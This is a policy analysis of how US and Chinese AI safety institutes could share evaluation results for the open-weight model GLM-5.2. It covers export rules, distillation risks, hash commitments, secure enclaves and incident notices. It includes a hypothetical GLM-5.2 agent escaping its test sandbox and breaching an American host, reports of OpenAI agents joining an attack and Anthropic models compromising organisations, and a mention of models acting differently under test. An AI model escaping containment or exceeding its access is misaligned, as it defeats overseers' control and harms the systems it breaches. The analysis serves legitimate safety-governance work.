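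Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, again opposed global rules that might constrain AI. A voluntary exchange of test methods fits within this position, but an agreement that neither country will release a model above a set score probably does not. Mutual recognition of test results, which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory has called for, might also look too much like a shared regulator.

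Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said China was willing to continue those talks. Asked on 16 November about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

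Chinese officials also connect safety with access to technology. In Geneva in 2024, they complained about American restrictions, and Roytburg described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September 2026. Instead, new American limits on remote access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chip restrictions and export controls remained in dispute after the summit.

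China is not known to have made the testing exchange conditional on chips. But a Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should help American testers measure its models while Washington tries to slow the companies that build them. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

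The two countries' existing agreement on scientific cooperation offers little help. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and it lapsed in August 2024 while the governments argued over new terms. The governments renewed it that December for five years, backdated to August. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The new version also added rules on researchers' safety and on sharing data in both directions.

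The US government's list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI, and the February 2024 version also includes techniques for assessing AI, so CAISI could not easily present a joint evaluation as ordinary basic research. The agreement does not forbid such work under a separate arrangement, but the two governments would have to negotiate one, with its own terms on confidentiality and ownership of results.

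### The distillation dispute

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, has become one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries' AI industries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

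Outsiders can check little of this. A developer can see from its records that a group of accounts is collecting answers in bulk, but it needs further evidence to link those accounts to a particular company. The claim about what the Chinese government knew presumably rests on intelligence. American developers also have a commercial interest in restrictions on cheaper rivals, although this does not make their evidence false. The New York talks still went ahead twelve days after the accusation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, suggested to Lim and Kok that later meetings could discuss distillation once the two sides trusted each other more.

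The dispute makes evaluation transcripts suspect because they can also be used as training data. If CAISI tested a closed American model on cyber tasks and gave the full transcripts to a Chinese institute, a developer that obtained them could train a model on them.

1. It splits each transcript into pairs. One half of a pair is the situation the model faced, such as an error message, and the other half is what the model did next.

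2. It uses CAISI's grades to keep the successful attempts and discard the failures. Sorting good answers from bad is normally one of the costly parts of distillation, and the evaluator has already done it.

3. It trains its own model to reproduce the successful responses. For a situation *x* and a response made up of the words or word fragments *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the sum −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the developer's model gives to each next fragment. The smaller the sum, the more likely that model is to respond as the American one did.

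4. It tests the result on new tasks and collects more examples where the model is still weak.

A developer distilling an American model does not need its weights. Transcripts made for a government tester could be more useful than those an ordinary customer can collect, because they might show the model working without safeguards or contain its full written reasoning. American developers usually hide or summarise that reasoning for customers, partly to make distillation harder.

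A small number of examples is sometimes enough to train a model. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small open-weight model, to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The s1 project, published in 2025, used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The researchers chose the questions for difficulty, variety and quality, much as an evaluator would. They trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on this set, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%.

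But the Qwen model was already strong at mathematics, and the small dataset probably drew out skills it mostly had. A weak model would gain much less from 1,000 examples of expert hacking. An evaluation also produces far fewer than 16 million exchanges. A test with five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, like the British institute's test of GLM-5.2, produces 350 transcripts. ExploitBench has 41 flaws and allows 300 messages for each, so a full run produces at most 12,300 messages. One set of transcripts would therefore be unlikely to let a Chinese developer catch up in general ability, but it could help with the narrow and dangerous skill the test measures.

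This concern doesn't apply to an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, because any developer could generate for itself the answers CAISI would share. Sharing only scores avoids the concern for any model, because scores contain no answers to imitate.

The dispute also affects Chinese testers who want to examine closed American models. A thorough evaluation involves automatically sending thousands of varied, difficult questions and saving every answer. To the developer, this looks much like distillation, especially if the tester has bypassed the bans on access from China. A Chinese institute that tested Claude in good faith could be accused of stealing from it, and publishing the transcripts to prove otherwise would make the answers easier to copy.

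### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The United States and China have shared sensitive safety techniques before. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began technical exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

The scientists worked on problems that both governments wanted to solve, including how to verify arms control agreements such as the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and how to prevent the theft of plutonium and enriched uranium. To prevent theft, a storage site needs barriers, alarms, instruments that measure the material, and records that show when some is missing. American specialists could explain these safeguards without describing how a warhead works. In 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated such a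 system at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing.

The programme collapsed the following year. On 25 May 1999, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox published a declassified version of its findings on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Cox Report alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, one of the most advanced. It described visits and conversations between scientists as one way China gathered secrets. American support for the exchanges disappeared. The report was probably not the only cause, because relations were already at a low point over the Belgrade bombing on 7 May, after which China had suspended its arms control talks with Washington.

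A US intelligence assessment in April 1999 concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably speeded up its weapons programme. The assessment could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage rather than from its own work, published sources and contacts with foreign scientists. Specialists at Stanford University later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. The suspected loss of W-88 information also appears to predate the exchanges, because American analysts had linked it to a 1992 Chinese test.

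The best-known investigation was of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom Los Alamos dismissed in March 1999. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material resumed slowly, through civilian channels. The two countries held another joint demonstration in 2005 and opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. For AI testers, the 1999 collapse is a warning that carefully limiting what an exchange covers may not protect it politically. The laboratories had chosen topics that could be kept separate from weapons design, but the exchanges still ended in a scandal mainly about other information.

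In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why countries share nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not others. This technology includes permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A country benefits if its rival has such devices, because an accidental or unauthorised launch by the rival could kill people in that country.

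Ding argues that the complexity of a technology affects whether countries can share it. They can share a simple safety idea by describing it. In December 1962 an American defence official described permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. More complex versions are built into the weapon, and using them well takes practical knowledge that people learn by working together. Scientists then have to explain enough to make the lock work without revealing how the warhead works. They can better judge how much to explain if they have dealt with each other for years.

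American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships after the Cold War, and their countries cooperated on warhead safety and security. When China sought help with permissive action links in the 1990s, the United States declined. Ding's explanation fits this contrast, but it rests on only a handful of cases, and other explanations are possible. The Soviet collapse had left thousands of warheads at risk, which gave the United States an obvious reason to help Russia, and helping China was much harder politically.

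If Ding is right, an account of how CAISI grades its tests should be fairly easy to share, while passing on the skill of getting a model's best performance would require regular contact between testers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a similar starting point for the current talks, EconoTimes reported, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. AI evaluation has an extra difficulty, though, because the agent software used to test how well GLM-5.2 can hack also helps it hack better, whereas a better lock does not make a nuclear weapon more powerful.

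## Which evaluation information could still cross

American and Chinese laws largely allow testers to exchange scores, most test methods and short incident notices. They are much stricter about transcripts, dangerous answers and unpatched flaws, which a careful tester would want to control even without legal restrictions.

The table assumes an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, a civilian recipient that is not on any restriction list, and material that neither government has classified. A dagger (†) marks a judgement inferred from the wording of the rules, which regulators have apparently never publicly applied to AI evaluations.

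| Information | US rules | Chinese rules | What the sender gives away | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and risk judgements | Outside the EAR | Ordinary data, unless a secret | Where the tester ranks the model | Now |
| Test methods | Mostly outside the EAR; some agent software needs a licence | Mostly free; the draft export list may cover bug-finding software | How well the tester can measure, and any tricks for raising performance | Grading rules and statistics now†; attack software only under licence, if at all† |
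| Test questions and answer keys | Licence for unpublished answers on listed agents | Possibly important data; the draft list would ban some microbe technology | The test's future value, and hints of what the state fears | Harmless samples now†; dangerous answers under licence from the US, perhaps not at all from China† |
| Transcripts | Depends on each answer; bulk-data rule for real users | Contract or assessment for personal data; possibly important data | Working attacks and material for distillation | After redaction† |
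| Unpatched flaws and safeguard weaknesses | Notice of a flaw is free; exploit know-how often needs a licence | Undisclosed flaws may go abroad only to the product's supplier | A usable attack | To the supplier now; from China to other testers, not until disclosure |
| Model access or weights | Open weights and remote use are free; company bans apply | Draft list treats remote use leniently; new restricted weights need a licence | Commercial secrets | Open weights now; closed models by supervised login, if the developer agrees† |
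| Incident notices | Outside the EAR without the technique | Free without secrets or flaw details; police recipients need approval | An embarrassing failure | Now, with agreed fields† |

If the recipient is on the Entity List, as Z.ai and BAAI are, an American sender is mostly limited to scores and public material. The rules can also make an exchange lopsided. For example, CAISI is allowed to tell a Chinese tester about an unpatched flaw in an American browser, but the Chinese tester is not allowed to tell CAISI about such a flaw.

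Redaction works better for some transcripts than for others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* says that full transcripts help evaluators verify results and find mistakes in the method, but can also reveal hazardous information. It suggests removing sensitive details that are not central to the result and restricting who sees high-risk reports. In a cyber test, the sender could delete the commands and keep a log of each stage, such as "crash reproduced at message 143". Two testers could compare logs to see where their runs diverged, but they could not check whether the deleted commands had the effects recorded in the log. Removing the dangerous details from a biology answer may leave nothing useful.

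### What researchers think rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge joint safety work by four risks. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

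They apply these criteria to four areas of work. They conclude that cooperation is easier on verification mechanisms, which check claims about an AI system, and on shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can be limited to claims that both sides already know about, and protocols mostly write down existing knowledge. They add that the greater difficulty of cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations is no reason to avoid it. The ranking is a qualitative judgement by 22 authors at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might weigh the risks differently.

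Much of what CAISI and the Chinese institute would exchange about GLM-5.2 falls in the easier areas. An agreed test procedure is a protocol, and proof that a score was fixed in advance is a simple form of verification. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in studying whether tests are reliable, or in testing for false and biased content, than in measuring cyber-attack skills. They also consider writing a dataset together safer than testing together, which may give the partner privileged access to models and systems.

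Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. They found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, but weak overlap on information disclosure. Both countries wanted standardised tests before and after release, but the content of those tests differed. CAICT's benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while American policy focused on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet.

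They recommend that governments discuss national-security capabilities and possible red lines, and that standards bodies handle reliability and commercial product safety. Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, would cover newer methods. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the main American one, an executive order by President Biden, has since been rescinded. Shanghai AI Laboratory's later biological and cyber tests have also narrowed the gap in content.

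More recent proposals are less ambitious than a joint programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own practice and shares selected information on threats and on detecting dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses the idea and stresses that neither side would make its testing conditional on the other's. In Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests exchanges on evaluation, parallel exercises, shared terminology and incident communication.

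Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested more specific topics at a Brookings event in October, including tests for loss of control, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and test environments that a model cannot escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Secure test environments look especially suitable, because better containment protects both countries and does not improve a model's hacking ability. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because the necessary data do not exist. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

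### Whether test methods give too much away

The main objection to sharing methods is that some of them improve the model they are meant to measure. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a prompt that markedly raised performance on many tasks. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill as a target. And the choice of tests can reveal what a state fears. If most of CAISI's private cyber tasks involved one make of industrial controller, a reader might guess that American power stations depend on it.

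Testers could share how they measure a model without sharing how they elicit its best performance. CAISI has already published many of its measurement rules for GLM-5.2, and those rules do not help anyone attack a network. Testers can also name broad subjects, such as biology and cyberattacks, without listing the facilities they worry about.

The separation has a drawback, because weak elicitation lowers scores, as it did in CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2. Two testers who use only simple public software may get comparable scores that both understate the danger, so they should report those scores as lower bounds.

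The objection is strong against sharing software for building attacks or tests modelled on real infrastructure, but weak against sharing statistics and grading rules. Americans also benefit if Chinese testers catch a dangerous capability before a developer releases a model's weights, much as a country benefits when a nuclear rival has better locks on its weapons.

### Publication and joint reports

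Publishing is the simplest route for harmless information. It usually takes the material outside the EAR and requires no agreement between the two sides. A Tech Policy Press article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cites an evaluation which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuses bioweapon requests less reliably than American models do. Regulators in both countries can read that finding. In the other direction, Concordia AI launched the second version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, according to AI Safety in China.

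Published results are often too vague to check. In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk. But according to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of its results, so American testers cannot rerun those tests on the same models.

Experts from both countries can draft joint reports together, and the EAR permit them to exchange drafts that they intend to publish. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (2024) involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. Scientists from Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley, helped organise the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agenda for safety research. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance (2024)* collects shorter joint statements, including several from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series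 of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

Such documents mostly summarise known research or state shared concerns, so they contain few new results. A future report could add an annex in which American and Chinese testers publish scores for the same open-weight models. Its American authors would have to check their grants first, because the National Science Foundation bans funding for work with listed institutions.

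### A host in a third country

Singapore is an obvious host because it has an AI safety institute and working relations with both countries. It could provide a meeting place, hold sealed results until both sides were ready, or run tests itself.

Moving material through Singapore does not remove the original restrictions. CAISI's controlled biology answers would remain subject to the EAR there, and passing them on to Shanghai would be a re-export. Showing them to a Chinese citizen on the host's staff could also count as a re-export. China's rules on data and undisclosed flaws apply to transfers to Singapore as they do to transfers to Washington.

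The host is more useful if it writes the test questions itself. Questions that Singaporean testers wrote without controlled American content would generally fall outside the EAR, though Singapore has its own export controls. Both visiting institutes could then use the same questions without revealing their private tests.

Some Chinese experts prefer a larger forum. A report summarised by Concordia AI criticises cross-border evaluations for including only a small group of countries, and proposes shared tools and testing platforms under the United Nations. A small arrangement in Singapore seems more achievable for now, given Trump's opposition to global rules.

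### Running the same test in parallel

Two institutes can compare results without exchanging any sensitive files if they run the same public test on the same public model. For GLM-5.2 they could use ExploitBench, provided that the version they choose is public. They would need to agree on the following before starting:

1. The exact model files, including whether to use the compressed version.
2. The agent software, the prompts and the limit of 300 messages per task.
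3. The number of runs, and how to treat a run that crashes.
4. The grading rules, and which figures each side will publish.

The number of runs matters because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose GLM-5.2's true average on the 41 tasks is 21.4%. If each institute runs the test *k* times and the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(2p(1 − p)/41k), where p is 0.214. With one run each, this is about 9 percentage points, so even an 18-point gap could be due to chance. With five runs each, a gap of about 8 points could be. These are upper limits because the model will solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

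Biology results also need a common grading standard. The two institutes could both grade the same 100 answers to harmless questions, such as how to grow baker's yeast, labeling each answer's practical steps as "detailed" or "not detailed". Suppose they agree on 84 answers and each labels 70 as "detailed". Chance alone would produce 58% agreement (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is (0.84 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement. The institutes would then know roughly how far to trust a comparison of their private results, although dangerous questions might cause disagreements that harmless ones do not.

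### Proving that a score was fixed in advance

An institute that sees the other's score first could adjust its own. The two institutes can prevent this with a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find another file that produces the same string.

1. Each institute writes its scores and settings in a file, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*.
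2. It computes the hash of the two together, H(r, m), and sends only that string.
3. Once both strings have arrived, the institutes exchange their files and random numbers.
4. Each recomputes the other's hash. If it matches, the file has not changed since step 2.

The random number *r* is needed to keep the score hidden, because a score to one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values between 0 and 100. Without *r*, the recipient could hash a file for each value and see which one matched.

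A matching hash does not prove that a score is correct. A tester could run the test twenty times and commit only to the result it liked best. Agreeing on the number of runs beforehand helps. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, a partner that doubts the score can also repeat the test.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to publish a test without its answer key. Experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash each answer together with its question. They also answer one another's questions, and an organiser keeps only the questions for which enough of the hashed answers match. Anyone can then hash a model's answer the same way and compare it with the published hash.

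The method suits questions whose answer is something like the name of a chemical, but not those that ask for an explanation, because changing a few characters of the answer changes the hash. Someone could also find the answer by hashing guesses until one matches. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow formula that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take one core a week, but 1,000 cores could do it in ten minutes. A capable model could shorten the search by ranking the most likely names first. CAISI should therefore not assume that hashing a dangerous answer makes it safe to publish. The questions would also still be visible.

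### Testing without showing the questions or the model

For an open-weight model, a tester can keep its questions private by running the model on its own computers. A closed model is harder, since the developer does not want to hand over the weights and the tester does not want the developer to see the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. It works roughly as follows:

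1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software inside. Each party checks that the hash matches the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads its questions and grading code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It can accept hidden passages if a program confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
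5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed result. It then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

An early trial in 2024 involved Anthropic, the British AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the files were in place. The trial showed that a company and a government body could share control of a test. But the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

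Trask and colleagues went further by testing a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Their partners were MLCommons, an industry group that supplied unused private questions from its AILuminate benchmark, and AVERI, an independent evaluation institute. The questions covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private set of questions.

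The trial protected both sides' material less completely than the full design would. Google could not replace all its proprietary code with open software in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI's staff graded the model's answers, so the answers left the enclave. In an exchange with China, those answers would raise the same concerns about distillation and export controls as any other transcript, so software inside the enclave would have to do the grading.

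The added computing time is a minor obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* reports a slowdown below 7% for a small model and near zero for a larger one. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort, even with partners who wanted the trial to succeed.

The location of the hardware would be a serious problem between rivals. According to the survey, products of this type give up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. American developers would not want their weights on a machine that Chinese engineers could open. A Chinese institute using an American cloud would have to trust that the chipmaker and the cloud company would not help the US government look inside. The EAR exempt some encrypted transfers, but not if the sender intends to store the data in China. A lawyer would have to work out how the exemption applies to an enclave that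 decrypts the data to use them.

Both sides could instead give everything to a trusted third party, an option that *TRUCE (2024)* also describes. This requires simpler technology, but the third party sees the model and the questions, and giving it controlled material is an ordinary export. With either arrangement, the parties should limit the number of tests, because someone who can change one question at a time and watch the score can gradually work out what the test rewards.

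### What an incident notice should contain

Suppose that a GLM-5.2 agent escapes from the Chinese institute's test environment and enters an American hosting company's servers. A useful warning could fit on one page:

| Field | Example entry | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and contact | Named duty officer, with a number that someone answers at night | |
| Time | Began at 02:10 UTC; noticed at 05:40 | |
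| System | GLM-5.2, running as an agent | Unpublished agent code |
| Intent | Accident during a test; nobody ordered it | Internal transcripts |
| Affected systems | One American hosting company; network addresses attached | Customers' names and files |
| Way in | Undisclosed software flaw; supplier informed | Details of the flaw |
| Current state | Agent stopped at 05:55; search for copies continues | |
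| Preserved evidence | Hash of the institute's logs | The logs themselves |
| Next message | Within six hours | |

The institute could later use the hash to show that it had not edited its logs after sending the warning. American officials would still have to compare the logs with the hosting company's records to check that they were complete.

The two governments also need to decide when to send a notice. EconoTimes reported that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn promptly of serious incidents involving its models. That wording does not settle who should send the warning if a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao proposes named contacts, agreed incident categories, and regular discussions between officials and technical experts.

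Choosing the contacts will take some negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. It describes a similar problem in China. The American contact should not be a police or enforcement body, because a Chinese sender would need approval under the Data Security Law before sending it anything.

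Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited information about incidents that are already public, China Daily reported. The summer of 2026 provided several examples. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic found its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. American and Chinese officials could each write a mock notice for one of these cases and compare them. They would discover disagreements about terms such as "contained" before an emergency.

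### What the two institutes could do next month

In January 2027, CAISI and an unlisted Chinese institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory could run a parallel test of GLM-5.2 using public software. They should agree on new settings, such as five runs with a different message limit, and exchange hashes of their results before revealing them. The settings need to be new because CAISI's score of 21.4% is already known, so a hash of that figure would prove nothing. They could also compare refusal rates, grade harmless biology answers together and practise with a mock incident notice.

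Even this modest exchange needs approval from higher authorities. CAISI would want the White House's support and advice on keeping the arrangement non-binding. The Chinese institute would need its secrecy office to clear the results and its supervising authorities to agree to the contact. Both sides should name the institutions, not individual researchers, as the parties.

Lawyers would have to look at anything that is not yet public:

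- CAISI's agent software, which may need a licence, particularly if the Chinese institute counts as a government body.
- Redacted logs of cyber tests, and any biology questions beyond harmless samples.
- The restriction lists on the day of transfer, because the suspended rule on affiliates could return on 10 January.

The institutes should leave out working exploits, answers about dangerous pathogens, the wording of attacks on GLM-5.2's safeguards, and conversations with real users. They should also exclude closed models from this first test. If GLM-5.2 finds a new software flaw during a run, the Chinese institute will have to cut that part of the log. The institutes should agree beforehand how to mark the gap so that CAISI does not mistake it for a failed run.
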